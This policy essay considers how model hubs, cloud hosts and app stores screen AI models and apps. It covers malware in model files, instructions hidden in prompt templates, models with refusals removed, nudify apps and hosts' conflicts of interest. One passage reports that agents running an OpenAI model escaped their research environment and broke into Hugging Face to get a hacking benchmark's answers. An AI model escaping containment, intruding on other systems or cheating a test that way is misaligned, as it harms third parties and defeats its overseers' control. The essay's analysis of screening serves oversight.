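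JFrog found a model that fetched a second, malicious model when opened, though the scanners had marked it safe. JFrog's own scanner extracts the code and examines what it would do, while the older method mainly checked the names of functions. Trail of Bits, another security company, has a stricter free tool that permits only functions on a list of safe ones. The list should stop more new attacks, but it will also reject harmless models that use an unusual function.

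In July 2025 the firm Pillar Security showed that an attacker could hide instructions in the prompt template that wraps each message. *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that Hugging Face declined to treat this as a security issue. The five models that Düzgün found sixteen months later used this method. The hidden instructions can be in ordinary words, so a scanner that looks for dangerous code may miss them. One attacker uploaded clean templates first and changed them later. All five models were still online on 27 November. Two days later, *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* (Dobler, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had blocked them. Düzgün has published a free tool that detects this kind of attack.

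In the same week, JFrog caught an AI agent publishing fake models that stole passwords and keys. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag one of them. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved that day, and JFrog found no real victims, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

### Why file scanning scales

Hugging Face can scan millions of models because each scan takes little computation and looks for known patterns. For example, a scan can check whether a pickle file contains an instruction to run a certain function, and the same rules always give the same result for the same file. Once someone has described a new attack technique, Hugging Face can add a rule for it and apply that rule to every file. Apple's notarization of Mac software, an automatic malware check, works similarly.

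Testing a model's behaviour requires running it and judging its answers. At Kimi K3's price, the refusal comparison would cost about $9 per model, or $29 million for 3.27 million models. The actual cost would be far lower, since most models on the hub are much smaller than K3 and many don't produce text. But someone would still have to decide which answers are unacceptable, a judgment that file scanning mostly doesn't require.

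### Deciding what a model may do

In June 2022, Hugging Face had to decide whether to keep hosting GPT-4chan. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, had trained the model on posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racism, and used it to run bots that posted there. Hugging Face first turned off the model's online demo and later blocked downloads. A file scan would have found nothing wrong, because the objections were to what the model wrote and what Kilcher had done with it. Some people defended the model as useful for research on hate speech.

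Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, argue that models are unusually hard to moderate because they can both contain harmful content and serve as open-ended tools. They studied incidents at Hugging Face, Civitai and the code-sharing site GitHub, and found that hubs were using licences, access restrictions and automated moderation, and were developing some policies in the open. Instead of deleting a model, a hub can restrict access by making users identify themselves or accept conditions, although this does little once copies are circulating.

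Models that imitate real people are a harder case for these methods. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted nearly 35,000 such models, mostly on Civitai, a hub for image models. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96 percent of the models depicted women. Most are small add-ons that let an image generator reproduce one person's face. A model of a politician may be used for satire, but the same technique can produce sexual images of someone who never agreed to them.

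Payment companies pushed Civitai to restrict the models it hosts. The site sold its own currency for generating images, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that it lost its card processor in May 2025. That month Civitai banned models of real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them. It cited pressure from payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that a similar site, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic and celebrity models in July under the same pressure.

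A card company can threaten a hub's whole income without testing any models. This pressure is quick but crude, because the company has no particular reason to protect satirical models when it makes the hub remove abusive ones. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* criticises the same companies for pushing out games and art that harmed nobody.

Civitai's users moved more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face, often under names such as "Test model". That was about a tenth of the deleted models, but users were still copying more when 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* appeared in July 2025. Hugging Face bans sexual content made without consent, but its policy did not expressly ban models of real people. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Hugging Face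 removed some of the models after journalists sent it links to them, left others up, and asked people to report what they found.

Hugging Face could have caught many of these copies without judging any images. Civitai had identified each file by its hash, a code calculated from the file's contents that is the same for every exact copy. Two researchers at the University of Zurich had a list of the deleted models' hashes. Comparing uploads with such a list takes about as little computing power as scanning for malware. An uploader can defeat the check by changing the file slightly. Someone also has to decide which models belong on the list, but Civitai had already made that decision here.

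### A behaviour test with a clear answer

Hugging Face also runs small browser applications called Spaces, which makes it a host as well as a hub. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the European non-profit AI Forensics asked the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces to undress the person in an AI-generated picture, and seven complied. Only 3 percent of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking their output. When the researchers set up their own Spaces, 73 percent of the requests were sexual, and 6.7 percent of the sexual requests targeted a minor.

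In a letter on the Joint Economic Committee (2026) website, Senator Margaret Hassan asked Hugging Face what review a Space goes through before the public can use it. She also asked about the company's reported statement that platform-wide filtering of prompts or outputs was technically impossible. Six days later, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically finds Spaces able to produce such images. Testing an application once is much easier than filtering everything its users do, so the prototype doesn't refute the company's statement. But it suggests that a hub could run a behaviour test by default when the harm is narrow and the result is easy to judge.

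Models intended for hacking are harder to judge. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the hub held more than 6,500 models whose refusals had been removed or weakened. Hugging Face bans models designed for unauthorised access or malicious code, and in October it removed one whose name advertised offensive hacking. Another unrestricted version from the same uploader, without those words in its name, stayed up, as did several models that other people openly marketed for attacks. Hugging Face did not explain why it treated them differently.

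If the rule depends on how an uploader describes a model, the uploader can evade it by writing a more innocuous description. A rule based on capability would be harder to evade, but it could also remove models that security workers use to test their own systems. Stokel-Walker quotes the developer of a tool for removing refusals, who says it simply makes a model answer questions. That describes what many users want from the tool, but the questions can include how to write ransomware.

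### Should hubs be liable?

A rule aimed at hubs would reach many models through a few companies. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) finds that only tens of platforms distribute models that can make sexual deepfake videos, connecting thousands of people who modify the models with millions of users. Stan's *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (2026) reports criticism that the EU's planned ban on "nudify" apps would miss the tools on Hugging Face.

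Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, objects that nobody is now responsible when a poisoned model causes harm, not even the hub that distributes it. He wants Congress to extend software liability to the distribution of models, though he is unsure how much liability hubs should bear. He also suggests that the Commerce Department require hubs to document where models come from and scan for known signs of poisoning. He relies on Protect AI's figures, which he gives as 352,000 suspicious files, but Protect AI counted issues rather than files. It found an average of nearly seven issues per affected model, and many were probably harmless.

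The main objection is that volunteers and small hubs could not handle the work. ClamAV and several pickle scanners are free, but someone has to review the models they flag. Suppose a volunteer hub holds 10,000 models and its scanner flags 3.7 percent of them, as Protect AI's did. Checking those 370 models at half an hour each would take 185 hours. If JFrog's false-alarm rate also applied, about 355 would be harmless. A volunteer who could be sued over the other 15 would probably delete all 370 or close the hub.

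A narrower duty would avoid most of this. The law could require every hub to run a recognised scanner, show the results and respond to credible reports within a few days. It could also protect hubs that did so from being sued over what the scanner missed. Only the largest hubs would have to investigate every flag. The duty to respond may matter more than the duty to scan, because Hugging Face already scans models and had sixteen months' notice of the template trick before Düzgün found attackers using it.

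Even a light screening requirement could push some uploaders elsewhere. Fedasiuk expects the most capable attackers to move to hubs outside American reach, and warns that added friction could send ordinary developers to Chinese hubs that do no screening. Civitai's users started rebuilding their collection on Hugging Face within a few weeks.

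## App-store review by Apple and Google

Apple and Google check other firms' software before customers can get it from their app stores, which is roughly what a host would do if it tested models before listing them. Apple has run the App Store since 2008, and Google runs Google Play, the main store for Android phones. In most countries the App Store is the only app store available on iPhones, so a developer rejected by Apple usually has no other way to reach iPhone owners, whereas an uploader rejected by Hugging Face can go to another hub.

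### From upload to removal

A developer first opens an account and proves who they are. Google treats this as a safety measure because a banned developer whose identity it knows cannot easily return under a new name. The check can still fail to reveal who owns the company. In a letter to Apple and Google, Senator Schmitt (2025) objected that both stores carried Chinese-owned VPN apps, which route a phone's internet traffic through the owner's servers. Some of the apps had ties to a Chinese military company that had been under US sanctions for five years.

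Next, the developer uploads the finished program with a description, screenshots and answers to questions about its content. The age rating depends on those answers, so a dishonest developer can get a low one.

Software then scans the app for malware and other violations. Google says in its security report for 2025 that it runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes, and it repeats checks after publication. Apple uses both human reviewers and AI, according to MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026). A reviewer tries the app and compares it with Apple's published guidelines, which cover safety, performance, business, design and law.

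If an app breaks a rule, Apple tells the developer which one. The developer can fix the app and resubmit it, or appeal. Updates also go through review. After approval, either store can still remove an app or close the developer's account, and developers on Apple's store can appeal either decision.

### What the stores count

Apple publishes much more than Google does. The figures below come from Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* and Google's report for the same year.

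| 2025 | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 9,100,620 | not given |
| Stopped before publication | 2,093,244 submissions | over 1.75 million apps |
| Apps removed from the store | 166,899 | not given |
| Appeals against removal | 26,305 | not given |
| Apps restored after appeal | 423 | not given |
| Developer accounts closed | 193,035 | over 80,000 |
| Review time | not given | not given |

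Apple rejected 23 percent of submissions, a slightly smaller share than the year before. That year it rejected 1.93 million of 7.77 million, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025). A developer may submit the same app several times, and each submission counts separately.

Most of the rejections had little to do with danger. Apple cited its performance rules, which cover things like crashes and unfinished features, in 65 percent of them and its safety rules in 7 percent. Removals were similar. Apple removed 90,608 apps for fraud, 72,271 under its design rules (mostly in a clean-up of outdated apps), and 360 for sexual or pornographic content.

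The number of apps a store blocks is a poor measure of how well it protects its users. Google blocked 2.36 million apps in 2024 and 1.75 million in 2025. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* takes the decline as a sign that fewer malicious apps are arriving. That may be right, but Google would also have blocked 1.75 million apps if it had caught half of 3.5 million bad ones, or all but 50,000 of 1.8 million. Telling these cases apart requires testing apps that are already in the store.

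Appeal results are just as hard to interpret. Apple restored 1.6 percent of the apps whose developers appealed. It says the rate is low because it had removed most of those apps for fraud or illegality, but the rate would be just as low if its appeals team rarely admitted mistakes.

Apple tells developers that it reviews 90 percent of submissions in less than 24 hours. It said in 2024 that its review team had more than 500 people. If 500 reviewers shared the 9.1 million submissions over 250 working days, each would handle about 73 a day, or one about every seven minutes. Software does some of the work, and many submissions are small updates, but few apps can get anything like a red-team exercise.

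### What gets through

Review seems to reduce ordinary malware. Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge studied records from 12 million Android devices in 2019. Google Play accounted for 87 percent of all app installations but 67 percent of the unwanted ones, a category that includes malware. Other app markets accounted for under 6 percent of installations and over 10 percent of the unwanted ones. An installation from another market was therefore more than twice as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play. Google Play was still the source of most unwanted installations because it handled most installations overall.

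Fraud is harder to catch because a scam app may contain no malicious code. The Washington Post found in 2021 that nearly 2 percent of the App Store's 1,000 highest-earning apps were scams.

The failures most relevant to AI models involve "nudify" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs. Both stores ban them. The Tech Transparency Project (TTP), a group that investigates large technology companies, tested the bans three times in 2026. It used AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist. It asked image and video apps to undress a clothed woman, and tried to put her face on a naked body with face-swap apps.

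| TTP's test | How it found apps | Apps that could undress someone |
|---|---|---|
| January | store searches and a list from CNBC | 55 on Google Play, 47 on the App Store |
| April | top ten results for seven search terms | 20 of 49 on Google Play, 18 of 46 on the App Store |
| October | top 15 results for 14 search terms, using accounts for a 13-year-old | 135 across the two stores |

The January count in *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, by the Tech Transparency Project (TTP), includes some apps that only put women in bikinis and some whose paid features TTP saw advertised but didn't test. The April share of about 40 percent, from TTP's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, applies only to search terms TTP chose because they were likely to turn up such apps.

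Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swap apps by hand and found that 109, or 70 percent, could make nude deepfakes, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*. Another 16 refused some attempts but not all, which leaves at most 30 that refused every time. Indicator also reports that the unsafe apps had almost 60 million downloads from Google Play.

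Apple partly blames developers who add the banned feature after approval, which it calls "bait-and-switch". *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes one such case, a network of more than 400 apps and websites that looked harmless and revealed a deepfake tool only after installation. Apple removed 19 apps in response, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). An attacker on Hugging Face used the same tactic with prompt templates. In *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026), Senator Ron Wyden asks whether the stores can monitor apps at all after approving them.

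But many of the apps barely hid what they could do. Bodiva, an iPhone app, had a template called "Show Off Body" that removed a woman's clothes with one tap. DreamFace, which had more than 10 million downloads across both stores, made a video of a woman undressing when TTP typed a plain request for one. Apple's store rated DreamFace suitable for children as young as nine. A reviewer could have found the problem in a few minutes with one photograph and a one-sentence prompt. Either no reviewer tried this, or the apps behaved differently during review.

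The stores also helped people find these apps. In April, the Tech Transparency Project (TTP) found that both ran ads for nudify apps in search results and that their autocomplete suggested searches leading to more of them. TTP's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) reports that by October both had blocked searches for words such as "nudify" and "undress", but that test accounts for a 13-year-old could still download dozens of the apps, with or without parental controls.

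TTP puts the 135 apps' total revenue at $3.9 billion. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) wrongly treats this as money that Apple and Google made. The stores' commission is at most 30 percent, or about $1.2 billion. Even that is probably far more than users paid in total to digitally undress people. The apps average about 41 million downloads each, so the list must include popular editing apps that most people use for other things.

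Apple and Google removed apps when outsiders named them. After the January report, Apple said it had removed 28 and Google removed 31. After the April report, Apple removed 15 and Google seven. In July, San Francisco's city attorney demanded that Apple remove eight apps and Google five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). In October, Apple tightened its guidelines three days after TTP asked it for comment. TTP, a small non-profit with a few test phones, was evidently finding apps that Apple and Google had missed or tolerated.

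### The dispute over Grok

In early January 2026, users of Elon Musk's social network X were using its built-in chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of women and children into sexual images. On 9 January, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and the separate Grok app until Musk's company fixed the problem (Reuters, *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app*, 2026). The senators argued that doing nothing would undermine the companies' claim, made in court and in public, that their stores are safer than direct downloads (Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*).

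iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff* notes that neither company removed the apps or published a reply. In April, however, NBC News obtained a letter in which Apple told the senators how it had responded. Apple had found both apps in violation and demanded a plan for better moderation, according to MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026). MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026) quotes Apple's finding that a later version of X had "substantially resolved" its violations. Apple rejected the Grok update and warned that it might remove the app, then accepted another version after further changes.

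Apple's threat may well have worked, although regulators in several countries were pressing Musk's companies at the same time. When TTP tested Grok's iPhone and Android apps in April, both refused to undress anyone. But rejecting an update doesn't withdraw the version already in the store, so people could download Grok throughout the dispute. Apple also acted in secret, so parents and developers of similar apps learned nothing about what it would allow. Microsoft had likewise applied private pressure and published no findings when it delayed Grok 4 the previous summer.

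Apple had made xAI fix one app, but TTP found that another app could still get a topless image from the same image service. The second app, an iPhone app called Uncensored AI, warned users that xAI might process their pictures, and then produced the image on request. Its developer in Tokyo told TTP that he used Grok for images and "had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content". A host that tested the model before selling it could have warned every developer who built on it.

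Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 Musk had accused Apple of favouring its partner OpenAI in the App Store's rankings. Removing Grok would have made that accusation easier to believe, but leaving it up made Apple look weak. Any host that sells several developers' models could face the same problem.

### What review costs developers

The delay is short for most developers, if Apple's 24-hour figure is right. Disputes take longer. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*, which covers complaints under an EU fairness rule, gives an average of 3.96 days to process each one. Developers filed only 48 in the year to July 2025, so most of those with a dispute either used the ordinary appeal or gave up. Google requires new individual developers to run a two-week trial with at least 12 people before they can publish.

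Vague rules lead to inconsistent decisions. Apple bans content that is "just plain creepy", and Google bans sexually suggestive poses by people who are "minimally clothed". TTP reads Google's rules as covering apps that put women in bikinis. Kindroid, a companion app that did so, replied that swimwear isn't sexual content under any standard definition. The lawyer for Reface, which offered bikini templates, said Google had investigated the app and found it fully compliant. A third developer, Facetrix, removed or restricted similar templates to be safe. A rule against "harmful" answers would cause hosts the same trouble unless they published examples and a pass mark.

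Some rules protect the store's income rather than its users. In August 2020 Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, added its own payment system to the game to avoid Apple's 30 percent commission. Apple removed Fortnite, and Epic sued. According to 9to5Mac, Apple defended the commission partly by arguing that it funds app review and that review keeps the store safe. In 2021 the trial judge rejected most of Epic's claims and accepted security as a legitimate reason to restrict where iPhone apps come from. But she ordered Apple to let developers direct customers to other payment methods.

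Apple complied by charging up to 27 percent on those outside purchases and showing users a warning screen. In April 2025 the judge found Apple in contempt and barred it from taking any commission on them. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but ruled that Apple could seek some fee, and sent the question of how much back to the judge. Over five years, the courts largely accepted Apple's safety argument for deciding which apps could run but rejected its attempt to stop developers from mentioning lower prices elsewhere.

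The EU went further with the Digital Markets Act, a law that limits how the largest platforms treat the businesses that depend on them. Since March 2024 Apple has had to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting what developers could tell customers about offers outside the App Store, and Apple appealed.

Governments can also put pressure on a company that can block software. Apple removed 2,045 apps in 2025 because governments demanded it, each only in the country that made the demand. Russia accounted for 1,213 of them, up from 171 in 2024, and China for 196, down from 1,307. All 39 apps removed in the United States belonged to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. Apple removed them to comply with an American law and restored them in February 2025.

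The American figure leaves out removals that follow informal pressure. In their January letter, the senators contrast the companies' slowness over Grok with how quickly, under pressure from the Department of Homeland Security, they removed apps that let people lawfully report immigration enforcement. Apple removed one of the best known, ICEBlock, in October 2025, yet the year's American total contains only ByteDance apps. If hosts became the usual place to stop a model, officials could informally press them to drop one, and a report that counted only formal demands would leave that removal out.

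### Notarization

Apple runs a much narrower check, called notarization, for Mac software sold outside its store. The developer sends the finished program to Apple, whose computers scan it for malware and check its digital signature, usually within minutes. If the program passes, Apple issues a ticket, which the Mac looks for when someone first opens the program. Apple doesn't consider whether the program is tasteful, useful or a competitor to its own, and it takes no commission. If Apple later finds the program is malicious, it can revoke the ticket. A determined user can override the Mac's warning and run the program anyway.

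When the Digital Markets Act forced Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones, Apple introduced a stricter kind of notarization for those stores' apps that adds a human check.

| | App Store review | Notarization for EU iPhones | Notarization for Macs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware scan | yes | yes | yes |
| Human check | yes | yes | no |
| Apple's rules on taste | yes | no | no |
| Who decides whether to sell the app | Apple | the other store | the developer or another seller |

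Apple notarized a pornography app called Hot Tub, and in February 2025 the independent store AltStore PAL began offering it to iPhone users in the EU. Apple said publicly that it did not approve of the app and would never allow it in its own store. Apple could set rules for its own store without deciding what every iPhone owner in the EU could install.

Notarization catches less than full review. In 2020 security researchers found that Apple had notarized Shlayer, a common family of Mac malware. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, testified in the Epic case that the Mac had more malware than Apple considered acceptable, and the courts were not persuaded that iPhones could safely rely on a similar system. That testimony served Apple's interests, but the figures for other Android app markets also suggest that looser distribution brings more bad apps.

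The separation also depends on who runs the check. Notarization is meant to protect users, but in July 2024 Apple twice refused to notarize a competitor, Epic's new store for EU iPhones, because a button and a label looked too much like Apple's own. Apple soon relented, after Epic complained in public.

Google also separates safety checks from selling apps. Its Play Protect software scans the apps on Android phones, including those from outside Google Play. In 2025 it identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside the store and warned users or blocked the apps. Google is extending its identity checks to developers who don't use its store.

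Something similar could work for models. A qualified tester could run the expensive capability tests once and issue a signed result tied to the hash of the weights, and any host could then decide whether to sell the model. New weights would need a new result, and each host would still have to test its own filters and settings. Enforcement is the weak point, because a rented server will load whatever weights a customer puts on it, without checking for a signed result the way a Mac checks for Apple's ticket.

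### How far the comparison with models holds

A reviewer can see almost everything a bus timetable app does by opening each of its screens. An app built on a model is harder to review because the model will attempt whatever people ask, and a reviewer can try only a tiny sample of requests. Nudify apps show what can get through when a store reviews this kind of software like a conventional app. DreamFace, for example, calls itself a maker of avatars and dance videos, but it can also nudify images when a user asks. Hosts would repeat the stores' mistake if they tested only the uses that a developer advertises.

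A host that runs a model's weights on its own machines has one advantage over an app store: it knows that the developer cannot alter the weights from outside. Much of an AI app runs on the developer's own servers, so the developer can change what the app does without sending Apple a new version. The host loses this advantage when the developer runs the model, as Anthropic does with Claude on Microsoft Foundry.

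Hosts also have more time to review each model than Apple has to review each app. Microsoft's catalogue has about 1,900 models, while Apple reviews 9.1 million submissions a year. If a host with a catalogue the size of Microsoft's had 500 reviewers, each would have fewer than four models to examine.

The comparison between app stores and cloud companies is weakest on the power to refuse. Apple blocked 2.9 million attempts in one month to install or launch apps from outside its store and the marketplaces it approves, according to Security Affairs' *Apple Blocks Over 2 Million Apps in 2025 Fraud Crackdown*. No similar control keeps an open-weight model off other clouds, and Kimi K3 had seven hosts on the day its weights were released. Apple's control is also incomplete, because many undressing tools are websites that any phone can open. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) lists search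 engines, advertising platforms and online communities alongside app stores as places where people find these tools.

Because hosts have less control than app stores, however, a developer that one host rejects unfairly can go to another, whereas Epic had to go to court. A host can also cut off access within its own service faster than a store can. TTP found that nudify apps kept working on its test phones after Apple and Google had removed them from the stores, but when a host withdraws a model it runs itself, customers can no longer use the model through that host.

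Phones also limit the damage a bad app can do. Each app runs in a restricted space, called a sandbox, and needs permission to read contacts or use the camera. Google says it stopped more than 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to personal data in 2025. A sandbox doesn't help when the output itself is harmful, because fake nude pictures and instructions for making malware do their damage after they leave the phone. For agents, the nearest equivalent is a limit on which tools and accounts the model can use. An insurer can let an agent read claims without letting it send email, but it has to set that limit itself, because the host usually doesn't know what the agent is for.

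Finally, the stores mostly serve individuals, while the clouds mostly serve companies. A parent can't inspect an app's code and has to rely on the store's rating, which relies on the developer. A large insurer has lawyers, security staff and a contract with its host, so it can reasonably do some of its own testing. A ten-person firm using the same catalogue is in a position closer to the parent's, and probably neither company could run a simulated network attack. A customer's own tests are also unlikely to protect outsiders, such as the people in the photographs, who were not customers of the app or the store.

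## Hosts that invest in and compete with the developers they would judge

Apple has a conflict of interest when it reviews apps that compete with its own. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have a messier one if they had to test models before selling them. They make competing models, and they also own shares in other developers, rent them machines and resell their products.

### Stakes and supply deals

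Companies spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55 percent more than a year earlier. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Amazon 26 percent of that market, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent. Their combined 61 percent is slightly below the 63 percent in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) for the same quarter a year before. These figures cover every kind of cloud computing, so the three companies' share of model hosting may be quite different. Some developers have also become cloud companies. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has 3 percent of the market and Anthropic has 2 percent.

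Anthropic has financial ties to all three hyperscalers. When it listed its shares on 19 November, Amazon and Google together owned about 28 percent of it, a stake worth more than $300 billion at the offer price, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that Amazon also holds notes it could convert into more shares. Microsoft committed $5 billion in late 2025, Fortune (2026) reported, and was among the suppliers that agreed to buy more stock at the listing.

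Much of the money flows back to the investors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on AWS by April 2036. The sources are weaker for the Google figure (Parameter) and the Microsoft figure (AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*).

| | Cloud share, Q3 2026 | Stake in Anthropic | Anthropic's spending commitment | Own models |
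|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26% | 14.7%, or 23.8% if it converts all its notes | at least $110bn by April 2036 | Nova |
| Google | 16% | 13.7% | reportedly $200bn over five years | Gemini, Gemma |
| Microsoft | 19% | up to $5bn invested, plus shares bought at the listing | $30bn | MAI |

OpenAI has similar ties to cloud companies. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after the developer restructured in October 2025, when OpenAI also agreed to buy $250 billion of Azure services. Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Amazon therefore has a financial stake in two rival developers and sells both companies' models on Bedrock, alongside Google's open Gemma models, as Info-Tech Research Group notes.

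Amazon and Google have little formal control over Anthropic. Their shares generally carry no votes, and a company belonging to the founders holds 50.1 percent of the voting power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). But both would still lose money if Anthropic's share price fell. Amazon's stake was worth roughly $155 billion at the offer price, so a test result that took 1 percent off Anthropic's value would cost Amazon about $1.5 billion, far more than the test itself would plausibly cost.

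Anthropic depends on the hyperscalers too. Cloud marketplaces supplied 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023.

### What the competition authorities found

In January 2024, to study these partnerships, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide documents. The FTC can issue such orders without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its staff then examined the terms of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

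The staff report, published in January 2025, found that the cloud companies had received shares or rights to revenue, some rights to be consulted or to exclusivity, and promises that the developers would spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch clouds and for other firms to get computing power and engineers, and that a cloud company could learn its partner's technical and business secrets. The report did not conclude that any deal was illegal.

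An independent panel at the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gathered evidence from cloud providers and customers for almost two years and published its decision on the cloud market in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of UK spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched provider each year. It blamed technical obstacles, fees for moving data out of a cloud, and Microsoft's licensing terms, which made some of its software more expensive to run on competing clouds. The panel recommended that the CMA prioritise investigating whether to give both companies "strategic market status", which would let it impose rules on them. In 2026 the EU was also targeting the two companies' cloud units for its "gatekeeper" rules, according to a Reuters headline.

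Neither authority was studying safety tests, but both findings are relevant to them. If few customers switch clouds, a refusal by their usual host will stop more of them from using a model. The host can then block a dangerous model more effectively, but it can also do more to hinder a competitor.

### Delaying a rival

Testing normally costs a host money because it delays sales, but a host with its own model may profit from the delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers want to spend $1 million a day on a rival's new model. The host keeps 20 percent of that spending as profit, compared with 60 percent on its own model. Listing the rival's model immediately earns the host $200,000 a day. If it instead delays the listing for a month of testing, and 40 percent of those customers use its own model in the meantime, it earns $240,000 a day. At these margins, the host earns more during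 the delay if over a third of the customers switch.

The host has the opposite temptation when it tests a partner's model. It earns a margin on reselling the model, rent on the machines and a share of any rise in the partner's value, so it would like a quick test and a good result.

Published criteria and a deadline would help with both. The host would have to say in advance what it tests and what counts as passing, though it could keep the test questions private. It would also have to put its own models through the same process and decide within, say, 20 days. It could also publish the dates on which each developer submitted a model and got an answer. This would expose blatant favouritism, but subtle bias would be hard to prove, since a host may list only a dozen important models a year and each raises different problems.

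If a host misses a deadline, sending the model to an outside tester at the host's expense would be better than approving or refusing it automatically. Automatic approval would be dangerous for the most capable models, and automatic refusal would reward the host for being slow. Outside testers would also generally be less biased, as long as the host couldn't choose the one most likely to agree with it.

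### Secrets learned in testing

Testing a closed model before release would give the host early access to it. A tester at Google would learn what a rival's model can do, where it fails and when it is coming out. The tester might also get access to a version without filters, which customers never see. The FTC's staff had a similar concern about hosts' access to their partners' information, but a legal testing duty would extend that access to every developer whose models the host sells.

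Hosts could keep their testers apart from the teams that build and price their own models. But outsiders would find it hard to check this separation, and testers who change jobs take what they learned with them. Alternatively, an outside tester could run the tests and tell the host only whether the model passed and which filters it needs. For an open-weight model, the problem mostly disappears once the developer has published the weights.

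### Small platforms and shared tests

A large testing bill would hurt small hosts most. If an expert test cost $500,000, it would take 0.5% of the revenue of a hyperscaler that earned $100 million from the model, but 25% of the revenue of an inference platform that earned $2 million from it, which is probably more than the platform's whole profit. In November 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis was tracking 209 companies that rent out AI chips (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025, *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*). A law that made each of them test every model would greatly reduce that number.

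Small hosts might also be unable to run hacking tests safely. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) recounts how agents running an OpenAI model escaped from OpenAI's research environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a hacking benchmark. The break-in began on 9 July 2026 and Hugging Face contained it on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't trace it to its own models until after 19 July. If even OpenAI can lose track of a hacking test for ten days, a small platform shouldn't attempt one.

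Hosts could avoid both problems by accepting one another's test results. If 20 hosts split the $500,000 bill, each would pay $25,000. Sharing results works for capability tests, but not for tests of a host's own filters.

Hosts that share a test also miss the same faults. Suppose a test has a 60 percent chance of catching a certain fault. If three hosts rely on that test, all three will miss the fault 40 percent of the time. If they run three independent tests, each with the same 60 percent chance, all three will miss it only 6.4 percent of the time. But independent tests help only if the hosts share their results. If each host acts only on its own result, all three will refuse the faulty model just 22 percent of the time, and the rest of the time customers can get it from at least one of them.

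It would be a mistake, though, for every host to copy every refusal. If each independent test wrongly fails a safe model 5 percent of the time, there is a 14 percent chance that at least one of the three hosts will wrongly refuse it. A mistaken refusal that spread to all the cloud marketplaces could be ruinous for a developer like Anthropic, which gets nearly half its revenue through them. Smaller developers have fewer direct customers and might not survive it.

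The hosts should therefore share evidence rather than conclusions. A host that found a fault would give the others enough detail to reproduce it, and each would then decide for itself. The developer could appeal to a tester that was not involved in the first decision, and the appeal would also need a deadline. In the meantime, the host could offer the model to a few customers, as Microsoft did with Grok 4.

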